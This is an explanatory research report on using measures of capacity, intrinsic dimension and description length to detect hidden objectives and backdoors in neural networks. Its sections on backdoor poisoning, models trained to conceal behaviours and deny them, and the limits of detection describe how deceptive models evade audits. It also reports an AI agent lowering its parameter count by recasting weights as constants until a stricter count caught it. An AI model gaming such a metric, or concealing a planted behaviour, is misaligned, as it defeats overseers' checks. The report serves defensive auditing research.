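# Measuring How Much Capacity a Task Demands, as Evidence of Hidden Objectives in AI Models

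## How spare capacity could bear on hidden objectives

A neural network can usually hold more information than its task requires. This surplus matters to AI safety researchers because a model might use part of it to hold an aim that it does not show in testing. If someone could measure how much information a task demands and how much a trained model has actually taken in, the difference might indicate that the model contains something extra. Whether it would in practice depends on what exactly one measures, and on distinguishing room for something hidden from evidence that something hidden is already there.

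### Why networks outgrow their tasks

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of parameters. A training algorithm sets them automatically, adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

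A loss function turns a network's mistakes into a single number, the loss, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, describe training as a walk across a landscape with one dimension for every parameter. Each point is one setting of all the parameters, and the height there is the loss.

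Pre-training a language model on an enormous body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples then gives it a particular skill or manner. Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that changes how the whole model behaves. Several test models with hidden behaviours that researchers now study got those behaviours through adapters.

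Designers choose a generous network size before training. According to the theory survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra parameters let a network fit many training sets exactly, and the usual gradient-based training methods often find such a fit in practice. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why larger networks are easier to train. It proves that a larger network has more parameter settings that compute the same function, some of them easier for training to converge to, and that good solutions become more common near the usual starting points. The wider networks in its experiments also learned faster.

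*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves that for some kinds of data, accurate small networks exist but cannot be found by minimising training error, because a small network has to sacrifice general accuracy to fit the outliers. A network's size therefore reflects what training needs, which can be far more than the learned function needs, so surplus size is normal in trained networks and is not a sign of a hidden objective.

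### Hidden objectives and backdoors

A hidden objective is an aim or behaviour that a model has but does not show in ordinary use or testing. For example, the UK AI Security Institute trained an advice chatbot to silently assume that every user is a woman, tailor its advice to that assumption, and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for catching deception, uses this model as a test case, alongside one that answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish.

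For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models of this sort, each with one of 14 behaviours ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers then trained a second adapter to stop the confessions and merged it with the one that carried the behaviour, so the concealment required its own training run and its own parameters. Researchers planted all of these behaviours, so they show that a model can carry a hidden objective but not how often ordinary training produces one.

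A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an invisible pixel or a special character to each message, labels the messages "not spam" and puts them in the filter's training data. The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail, so the attacker can get most spam through by adding it. Testing the filter on ordinary mail will not reveal the problem, because the filter remains accurate on unmarked messages.

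Manoj and Blum describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one". One classifier sorts the mail, and the other responds to the mark. The model has to store both in its parameters, which is why someone might connect backdoors with capacity.

Some hidden objectives are in a model's prompt rather than its weights. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the model receives its hidden objective in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, along with an order to keep it confidential. The control condition omits those instructions but uses the same weights. No inspection of the weights could distinguish the two conditions, so what follows covers only objectives that a model has learned.

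### Five quantities

Capacity is the most information or computation that a model of a given size and design can hold. Task demand is the least capacity with which a model can do the task to a stated standard, such as 99 per cent of test questions right. Used complexity is how much of its capacity a particular trained model actually uses. Capacity belongs to a design, demand to a task and used complexity to one individual model, so two networks of identical design, trained for the same task, can still differ in used complexity. Two subtractions give the remaining quantities:

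spare capacity = capacity − used complexity

excess use = used complexity − task demand

Spare capacity is the capacity a model leaves unused. Excess use is the capacity it uses beyond what the task needs. Their sum is the total slack, which equals capacity minus task demand. We can define the total slack without examining a trained model.

Suppose a small spam filter has a capacity of 100 bits, and sorting mail to the required standard takes 45 of them (both numbers are invented). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Three filters of this design might turn out as follows after training.

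| Filter | Capacity | Task demand | Used complexity | Spare capacity | Excess use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| With a backdoor that costs 10 bits | 100 | 45 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Clean, but has memorised 10 bits of odd emails | 100 | 45 | 60 | 40 | 15 |

The clean filter wastes five bits, as any trained network may. The backdoor raises used complexity by ten bits and lowers spare capacity by the same amount. The filter in the last row has no backdoor but has the same figures as the backdoored filter.

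### Room and use

Spare capacity is evidence only that something could still be added to a model, which matters to anyone worried about attackers or later training. Manoj and Blum measure this kind of capacity by counting how many irrelevant patterns a learner could memorise on top of a correct classifier. They call the general idea "excess capacity", which in this report's terms means spare capacity rather than excess use.

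Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. They write that when a network has far more capacity than its task needs, a backdoor has ample "wiggle room" and its traces blend into the noise of redundant parameters, whereas a backdoor stands out when the task takes up the whole network. In one of their comparisons, detection did get worse as models grew. They advise caution about the reason, because a larger model also gives a detector more features to overfit and different network designs are not strictly comparable. Even if spare capacity is the reason, it would make a backdoor easier to insert and harder to find, but would not make a given large model more likely to contain one.

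Excess use supports a different inference, that the model has already learned something besides the task. A learned hidden objective occupies capacity and counts towards used complexity, so an auditor would not find it in the spare capacity. In the table, the backdoored filter has less spare capacity than the clean one. A filter that used all 100 bits would have no spare capacity but 55 bits of excess use, so a lack of spare capacity is a poor reason to trust a model.

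Excess use also has innocent explanations, which probably account for nearly all of it in most networks. Networks memorise individual training examples and learn the same thing twice. They also pick up accidental shortcuts. Reese and colleagues mention image models that come to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and call such weaknesses "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones.

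An estimate of excess use is also only as accurate as the definition of the task. If an overseer defines a general-purpose language model's task as answering customers' questions, the model's knowledge of chemistry, French and chess all counts as excess. But if the definition covers everything the model can legitimately do, it becomes very hard to estimate how much capacity the task demands. Even an accurate estimate measures only how much extra information the model holds, so the overseer would still not know what that information is.

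### What a smaller model proves

Building a small model that does the task proves that the task demands no more capacity than that model has, but a failed attempt to build a smaller one proves very little, because a better method may succeed later.

AdderBoard, a public contest maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, shows unusually clearly how estimates of a task's demand can depend on the methods used. The challenge is to build the smallest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test sums. Two AI coding agents supplied the starting points, with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several researchers then noticed that accuracy fell sharply at around 800 parameters. The drop reflected the limits of the methods people were using, but it could easily have been mistaken for the true demand of addition.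 Other contestants shared parameters between parts of the network and changed the training recipe, and the contest's list came to include a trained network with 62 parameters and one with 10 whose author had worked out the weights by hand. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent had built a working adder with 5.

Each new record for the smallest working model lowers the upper bound on the demand but doesn't establish a lower bound. In the spam example, suppose the smallest known filter takes 55 bits. The demand is then at most 55, the slack in the 100-bit design is at least 45, and a filter known to use 60 bits has an excess of at least 5. If someone later builds a 48-bit filter, the excess is at least 12. Further searching can only raise these minimums. Showing that there is no slack would require an argument that rules out every smaller model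 at once.

For some tasks, it is possible to show how much capacity a model needs at minimum. A model that must reproduce a list of 1,000 coin flips needs about 1,000 bits for nearly every such list, because there are too few shorter descriptions to cover them all. It is hard to see an equivalent argument for recognising spam or holding a conversation, and no general procedure can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

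It is fairly easy to show that a network has spare capacity, but this is weak evidence of a hidden objective because almost every network has some. Clearing a model would mean showing that it uses almost no more complexity than the task demands, which requires a lower bound on the demand. Making a case against a model requires a lower bound on the complexity it uses, as well as a small rival that does the same task. If an auditor compresses the suspect filter to 60 bits, that is only an upper bound on the complexity it uses, so subtracting the 48-bit upper bound on the demand does not establish an excess of 12 bits. The filter might use 46 bits and the task might demand 45, which would leave an excess of only 1 bit.

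Papailiopoulos attributes the gap between the records for hand-made and trained adders to the fact that training may not be able to find a network that can be built by hand. Task demand, as defined above, is the smaller figure, since it is the least capacity with which any network could do the task. A trained network with no hidden objective will therefore nearly always show some excess capacity. An overseer may do better to compare a suspect model with clean models that went through the same training, if any are available.

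### Three questions for the evidence

To use any of this, an overseer must be able to measure the quantities in units that permit subtraction. Parameters are a crude unit, since one parameter can store many bits or none. A parameter count can also be lowered just by changing what counts as a parameter. During Ganesan's search, the agent "reached one parameter" by rewriting four of the weights as constants in the surrounding program, until a stricter count restored the figure to five. If this can happen with a network that only adds, measurements of a language model need at least as much care about what is counted.

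The method also works only if a hidden objective takes up a measurable amount of capacity. The ten bits in the table were an assumption. In a model that has already learned what flattery is, or what advice people tend to give women, a hidden objective may require only a slight redirection of mechanisms the model needs for its ordinary work. If that redirection takes a few hundred bits and the estimate of used complexity is uncertain by millions, subtracting the estimate from the model's total capacity won't reveal it.

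Whether models with hidden behaviour measure differently from clean ones has to be tested. One group within TrojAI expected a backdoored network to use more of its available internal states. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined the idea that a poisoned network should have larger weights, because it must react strongly to a small trigger. In a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights separated poisoned networks from clean ones no better than chance. But a simple classifier given the size of each group of weights separately was right about 64 per cent of the time on networks it had not seen, so the poisoning had left some trace in the weights.

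## Counting the parameters a task needs by training in random subspaces

In 2018 Li and colleagues proposed a way to estimate task demand more tightly than a raw parameter count does, without designing a smaller network. They kept all the parameters but let training move them in only a few directions, then looked for the smallest number of directions that still gave good results. They called this number the intrinsic dimension. It counts directions in parameter space and is separate from the dimension of a model's internal activations.

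### How the method works

Take a network with D parameters. The experimenter gives them random starting values, as in ordinary training, and freezes these values as a long list, θ0. The experimenter then draws a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is usually much smaller than D, and freezes that as well. Training can change only the d numbers in a short list, w, which fix all the parameters through the equation

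θ = θ0 + Pw

Each column of P is a random direction in parameter space, and each number in w sets how far to move along one of them. Moving along a direction changes all the network's weights at once, in fixed proportions. Training can therefore change the weights in only d independent ways, and the networks it can reach form a d-dimensional subspace. The numbers in w start at zero, so the network starts at θ0, and training then adjusts them in the usual way to reduce the loss.

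The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d until performance reaches 90 per cent of what the same network achieves with all D parameters free. Li and colleagues first tried requiring 100 per cent, but the number of dimensions needed varied widely. Matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly all D dimensions, while in other cases the restriction slightly improved performance, so fewer were needed. They chose 90 per cent as a compromise after looking at how performance rose with d.

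The toy example can be checked by hand. It has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Training can move the parameters only along d random directions, and each sum changes in proportion to the distance moved along a direction, so training has to solve ten linear equations in d unknowns. With nine directions there is almost never a solution, but with ten there is exactly one, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

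The other 990 dimensions are redundant, since one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions without changing the ten sums. A random flat slice meets a flat set of solutions when their dimensions add up to at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will miss another line but hit a plane, if both extend far enough. For a real network, the set of good solutions is curved and has no sharp boundary, so its dimension has to be measured experimentally.

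The result is an upper bound on task demand, measured in adjustable numbers, just as the size of any small model that works is an upper bound. The procedure trains a new network and doesn't examine the suspect model. Excess use is used complexity minus task demand, and this procedure can supply only the task demand.

### The first measurements

Li and colleagues tried the method on image classification and control tasks, using networks that are tiny by current standards. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image.

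| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photograph collection (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
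| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing the video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| MNIST digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

In the first row, at least 198,460 of the 199,210 parameters are slack, though an ordinarily trained digit classifier may still use many of them.

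The ImageNet figure is only a lower limit, because with 500,000 dimensions the network reached 34 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.5 per cent with full training. Each run took about a week on four graphics processors.

For the last row, the researchers kept the digit images but assigned the labels at random, so the network could only memorise them. A network that needed about 750 dimensions for the real labels needed 190,000 for the random ones. The method can therefore detect memorisation, at least when there is nothing else to learn. The network needed 3.8 dimensions per random label for all 50,000 images but 18 per label for a tenth of them, perhaps because it reuses the same computation for many labels. An auditor therefore has no standard rate for converting excess dimensions into a number of memorised examples.

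More recent figures cover an even wider range. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that a small equation-solving network trained along ten random directions reached the same final loss as with full training, though it took longer. Some of the networks in the next study needed about half of their dimensions.

### One task, several answers

The same task can have quite different dimensions in different networks, so the table is not simply a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digit images, using the same rearrangement for every image. The architecture of a fully connected network does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and its dimension stayed at 750. The convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels, and its dimension rose from 290 to 1,400 (a summary table in the paper's supplement gives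 650 instead of 1,400).

Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, made a broader comparison using networks that predict a material's properties from its atoms and the bonds between them. The researchers cut three network designs to between about 84,000 and 87,000 parameters each and trained them on six properties. Their standard for the numerical predictions was an error at most 10 per cent above that of the same network with every dimension available.

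To predict the band gap, a property that separates electrical conductors from insulators, the ALIGNN design needed about 10 per cent of its dimensions, while the other two designs needed roughly half. All three could predict a material's stiffness with about 10 per cent. Training on less data also reduced the number of dimensions needed. For the band gap, one of the designs needed 40 to 50 per cent of its dimensions with the full dataset, about 20 per cent with a quarter of the data, and at most 5 per cent with a tenth. Each of those figures is relative to what the network could achieve with that much data, so the smaller datasets also set an easier target.

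These fractions are far higher than the 0.4 per cent for handwritten digits, but part of the gap is probably because Shoaib and Li used a stricter standard, letting the error rate grow by only a tenth. The digits figure is for reaching 90 per cent of full performance. If a classifier is 98 per cent accurate, that means about 88 per cent accuracy, which is six times the error rate.

The two studies had different results on whether intrinsic dimension grows with network size. Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks on the digits. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. They concluded that every extra parameter adds a dimension of redundancy. But when Shoaib and Li widened ALIGNN from about 86,000 parameters to 1.06 million, the dimension needed to predict stiffness grew about twelvefold, in proportion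 to the parameter count.

Some of this may again be due to the target, since a wider network that performs better has a higher target to match. On CIFAR-10, the measured dimension of Li and colleagues' fully connected networks varied fivefold when each had its own target, but only by a factor of 1.5 when all had to reach 50 per cent accuracy. Still, the ALIGNN result is a reason not to assume that task demand stays constant as a network grows. If demand grows in proportion to network size, a larger model has no greater share of spare capacity than a smaller one.

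The form of the answers can greatly change how many parameters a task needs, even with the same model and problems. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems with 14 styles of written solution. They used adapters of different sizes in place of random subspaces, and compared how many trainable parameters each style needed to reach the same accuracy on the training problems. Giving the answer directly took 5,246 million, which is more than the model itself has because the largest adapters contain more parameters than the matrices they modify. Writing a short program for a computer to run took 1.49 million. Brief explanations took 3.9 million, but inserting two irrelevant steps into each explanation raised that to 533 million.

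School mathematics has no single dimension, even for one model, because the measured figure depends on the data and the form of the output. An overseer would have to hold both of these and the network fixed to compare two figures.

### How far the estimate moves with the procedure

Suppose the overseer does fix all of these. The answer still depends on how the experiment is run, and the geometry of the landscape explains much of why. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found that the chance of success jumps from near 0 to near 1 as d passes a threshold. They derived the threshold from how large the region of low loss looks from the starting point:

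threshold dimension = D − (apparent width of the low-loss region)²

They define the apparent width by projecting the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around θ0, much as the moon appears on the night sky, and measuring the projection's average extent over random directions. The square of this width behaves like a dimension. If the projection covers most of the sphere, even a slice with few dimensions will probably intersect the region. The theorem guarantees an intersection only when the region's image on the sphere is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks, but it still explains the trends in the experiments well.

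A stricter target shrinks the region, so the threshold rises. Li and colleagues had already found that this effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet, which is a more modern image network, needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach the target set for the older convolutional network, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90 per cent of its own much better result.

The region looks larger from a better starting point, so the threshold falls. Larsen and colleagues found that training networks normally for as few as 4 to 16 steps before restricting them to a random subspace reduced the number of dimensions needed for high accuracy.

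In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure more systematically. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came within a set tolerance of the loss from full training. Making the tolerance 20 times looser reduced the estimate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the network and the type of matrix. They then changed the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the landscape into steps. On a small convolutional network, gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW. On a small fully connected network there was no difference. The slices were the same for both optimisers, so the extra dimensions made up for a weaker search, not a lack of solutions.

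The type of random matrix can also affect the measured dimension. For the fully connected network, a matrix of independent random numbers gave 939 dimensions, and a more structured matrix, which requires less computation, gave 1,195. For the convolutional network, the matrix of independent numbers gave the higher figure, 6,144 compared with 3,072. Shoaib and Li compared four types on one of their tasks and found little difference, so the effect does not appear in every case. Li and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that results don't vary much between random draws of the same type of matrix.

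In the most awkward case, an 11-million-parameter ResNet, Cheng and colleagues first estimated that CIFAR-10 needed about 6,000 dimensions. They then retrained the full network with better-matched settings, which lowered its loss and so set a stricter target. None of the subspace sizes they had tried could reach it. In a separate comparison, with more data and more careful tuning, a subspace of about a million dimensions matched the full network's accuracy on new images. They describe their figures as "protocol-dependent end-to-end thresholds rather than intrinsic constants", which seems right.

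An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two can show that digit recognition needs far fewer than 199,210 parameters, but it cannot detect a hidden behaviour that adds a few dozen dimensions to a task that needs several hundred.

The 90 per cent standard is another problem for that purpose. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one email in a hundred in a spam filter's training data. The filter has a second task to learn, but a subspace run can reach 90 per cent of full performance without learning it. The measured dimension could therefore be the same for poisoned and clean data.

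### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Apart from the Gemma experiments, which used adapters, the experiments so far started from random or nearly random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same equation to language models, with θ0 as the pretrained weights. In one of its tasks, MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, after training on about 3,700 examples. BERT-base, an early language model with 110 million parameters, needed 1,861 dimensions to reach 90 per cent of the performance it reached with full fine-tuning. A variant of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer reduced this to 1,608. For RoBERTa-large, a bigger and better-trained model, the two figures were 322 and 207.

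They also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. Each task's dimension kept falling, though the model was not training on any of them. Across a range of existing models, the larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions for MRPC. Larsen and colleagues' geometry suggests that pretraining acts like a very long version of their few preliminary steps, bringing θ0 so close to good solutions for many language tasks that a low-dimensional random subspace will contain one.

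Recognising paraphrases takes more than 1,861 numbers, because that figure counts only the entries of w in θ = θ0 + Pw and leaves out the 110 million pretrained parameters in θ0. Those parameters already contain nearly everything the model needs for the task, from vocabulary to grammar. If pretraining had also taught the model to judge paraphrases, the figure could have been close to zero, even though the skill would still take up room in the weights. A low figure is therefore a sign that the pretrained model already holds a lot that is useful for the task. Aghajanyan and colleagues likewise write that a model which compresses new tasks well should itself be considerably complex.

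The standard is also lenient here. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) later reported that BERT-base scored 84.5 per cent on MRPC with full fine-tuning and 69.7 per cent with its main layers frozen. Ninety per cent of the full score is 76 per cent, which a model can reach with less than half of the improvement that fine-tuning those layers brings. The two groups' set-ups differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the 1,861 dimensions achieved.

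For an overseer, the main limitation is that the count leaves out θ0, the frozen pretrained weights. A backdoor that entered during pretraining is in those weights and adds nothing to the count, so a clean BERT and a backdoored one could both give 1,861 for MRPC. The same applies to the even smaller figures in recent work, such as the 13 parameters that, according to *Neural Thickets* (2026), were enough to teach a model mathematical reasoning tasks. The count also doesn't limit what ordinary fine-tuning may have added to a model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights, so a developer who could have taught the task with 1,861 numbers may have put in much more.

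### Directions chosen with hindsight

Random subspaces need more dimensions than well-chosen ones, because most random directions have little to do with the task. Larsen and colleagues also trained a network normally, recorded its path through parameter space, and built a subspace from the main directions of that path. When they trained the network again inside this subspace, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy, depending on the network and the data, while random subspaces of that size did much worse.

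Zhang and colleagues did the same for fine-tuning. They extracted 32 directions for each of BERT-base's 12 main layers (64 for the largest task) and, within those layers, trained only the position along each direction. The average score over eight language tasks was 81.2, against 82.1 for full fine-tuning. With the same number of random directions it was 72.5, only slightly better than the 69.8 from freezing those layers. They still trained the input embeddings and the final classifier in full, so the total number of trainable parameters was much larger than 32 per layer.

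These experiments do not show that the random method overestimates the true dimension, because the same reasoning would give every task, including ImageNet, an intrinsic dimension of 1. Once ordinary training has found a solution, one can draw a straight line to it from θ0 and use the direction of that line as the only column of P. A single number, the distance to travel, then reproduces the solution exactly. The information about the task is now in P, which the parameter count leaves out, instead of in w. A random matrix avoids this problem because a computer can regenerate it from a short seed that contains nothing about the task.

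A fair count for chosen directions has to include the numbers needed to describe them. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) includes them when counting for groups of related tasks. One experiment used 30 versions of digit recognition, each with its pixels scrambled differently. A convolutional network with 21,840 parameters needed 400 random dimensions to learn each version on its own. Zakerinia and colleagues then learned ten directions for all 30 versions to share, and described each direction with 65 numbers inside a random subspace of its own. The directions took 650 numbers in total, and each version needed another ten for its position along them. That makes 950 numbers altogether, or about 32 per version, compared with 400 when each version was learned separately.

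The savings depend on how much the tasks have in common. For 100 small classification tasks drawn from a more varied set of photographs, the average fell from 1,500 to 36. When the 30 digit tasks differed in their labels but not their pixels, it fell only from 300 to 167.

This shows that the dimensions needed for related tasks do not simply add up. With the shared directions in place, each version of digit recognition needed ten numbers of its own. If a hidden behaviour overlaps with a model's ordinary work to a similar degree, it could add far fewer dimensions than it needs when learned alone. But the comparison is loose, because Zakerinia and colleagues produced a separate set of weights for each version, while a backdoored model has to fit both functions into one set.

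## Counting the bits a task needs

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model, or to write down data with the help of a model, under a stated code. It is a more direct measure than a count of trainable parameters, which leaves out how much information each parameter carries. The spam-filter example assumed units of this kind, and in principle one such figure can be subtracted from another.

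### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same 1,000 emails, but only the sender knows which are spam. The sender wants to pass on the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a model, each label takes one bit. If both people have a model that gives each possible label a probability, an efficient code uses −log2 p bits for a label with probability p. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability close to 1 takes almost none.

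The receiver needs the model before these savings can begin, so the sender has to describe it first. The whole message then has length

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D | M) is the length of the data, here the labels, given the model. This is the two-part code. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that makes the sum smallest. Two invented spam rules show the trade-off.

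| Model | L(M) | Average bits per label | Total for 100 emails | Total for 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Crude rule, right 90% of the time | 20 | 0.47 | 67 | 489 |
| Better rule, right 98% of the time | 200 | 0.14 | 214 | 341 |

With 100 emails, the crude rule gives the shortest message, because the better rule takes more bits to describe than it saves. Above about 550 emails, the better rule gives a shorter message than the crude one.

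L(M) is the relevant term for task demand. If one could find the shortest description of any model that does the task to the required standard, its length would be the task demand in bits. L(D | M) measures only what the model fails to predict.

The obvious way to describe a neural network is to list its weights. A network with 100 million weights at 32 bits each takes 3.2 billion bits, whatever it has learned. Rounding every weight to four bits reduces this to 400 million, but the total still grows with the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that a network with billions of parameters must have a short description if it was trained from a random start on only a few examples, because one could send the random seed, the training program and the examples. This description would not be obvious from the final weights, and rounding or pruning them would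 not produce one nearly as short.

### Coding the data one item at a time

The prequential code (from "predictive sequential"), which Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, uses this idea of describing a network through its training. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that label in the same way, so the copies still match when they reach the second label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

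Here is the calculation for five emails, again with invented figures. In the last column, the final level is 0.2 bits per label, assuming the trained network gives each correct label a probability of 0.87.

| Email | Probability given to the correct label beforehand | Cost in bits | Cost above the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
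| 4 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The full message takes 4.7 bits. The trained network could have encoded the same labels in 1.0 bit, so the sender used the other 3.7 bits because the network had not yet learned the task.

Classifiers and language models usually train on a loss equal to −log p, so a graph of the loss on each new example also shows the bits per label. The area under the curve is the prequential code length. A horizontal line at the final loss divides this area in two. The part below the line is what remains unpredictable after training, and researchers commonly read the part above it as the bits needed to describe the model. The area above the line is small if the network learns the task quickly and large if it keeps improving slowly. If the network cannot learn anything, the curve stays flat and the area above the line is zero.

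Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write this estimate as

L(M) ≈ Σ [log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_final(Z_i)]

where Z_i is the i-th training item, P_i is the network just before it trains on that item, and P_final is the trained network. For ideal shortest descriptions, subtracting the length of the data given the model from the length of both together does leave the length of the model, apart from small terms. But practical codes only give upper bounds on the two lengths and, as with the spam filter, the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound on anything. Nor is there a way for the receiver to rebuild the network from only the bits above the line.

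Requential coding, the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, does give a valid code for a network. It involves a student network and a teacher network, with the teacher usually training on real data. At each step the student generates a numbered series of possible training examples from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender picks one in such a way that the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. When student and teacher nearly agree, an early candidate will usually do and the number is short. The total is roughly

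Σ KL(teacher ‖ student)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The receiver can rebuild the student from these numbers without ever seeing the teacher.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens (small units of text, or single pixels). The full prequential code was longer than the 3.2 billion bits of the raw weights, because it encodes every unpredictable detail of the data. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token, and its total was below four bits per parameter. That total was also well below the area above the final loss, a popular estimate that can therefore be much too high.

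### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, so it is the natural candidate for a description length that does not depend on the choice of code.

No program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to check all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. The two programs together might be only a few thousand bits long, but they would be a description of that string, which is a contradiction. Trying all the shorter programs does not help, because some of them run forever and there is no general method for telling which.

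Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system of proof has a limit beyond which it cannot show that a particular string needs a longer description, even though nearly all long strings do. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models have encoded terabytes. An auditor can therefore keep looking for a shorter description of a suspect network, but cannot prove that a description of millions of bits is the shortest possible.

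In practice, every valid code gives an upper bound on the bits a task needs, but the bound depends on the code or learner used and can be very loose. For example, a short program and a seed can produce the entire output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but a network trained on that output will probably fail to predict it, so the resulting bound will be about as high as for pure noise.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

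Finzi and colleagues make the learner's limits part of the definition. They consider only programs that finish within a set time T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program, X is the dataset, and E denotes an average over datasets of that kind. This is the two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of the winning program the data's epiplexity, for "epistemic complexity", and the second term its time-bounded entropy. A sequence of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and they prove that the same holds for pseudorandom output when the learner has only a realistic amount of time. A repeating pattern has little of either.

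One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They soon learned to predict rule 15 almost perfectly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which gave maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54 the loss fell slowly for a long time, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that generated some data is a poor guide to how much a network has to learn in order to predict that data.

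A model can also need more information than the program that generated its data, because it may have to infer what the program was given. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a table of probabilities for how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. The models saw the table and then the sequence. When part of the table was hidden, they had to read some probabilities from it and infer the rest from the sequence, and their epiplexity was higher than when the table was complete or entirely hidden. A clean model may therefore hold much more information than an overseer would expect from knowing how its training data was generated.

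More computing power usually raises the measured epiplexity, because the learner can find more structure. But another rule 54 experiment shows that it can also make epiplexity collapse. Models that predicted the final row directly needed longer descriptions as computing power grew, probably because they were learning about the patterns that drift across the row and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because such a model can apply the short rule repeatedly. As in the addition contest, an apparently stable estimate of a task's demand reflected the methods people were able to use. Finzi and colleagues expect such collapses to be uncommon with natural data.

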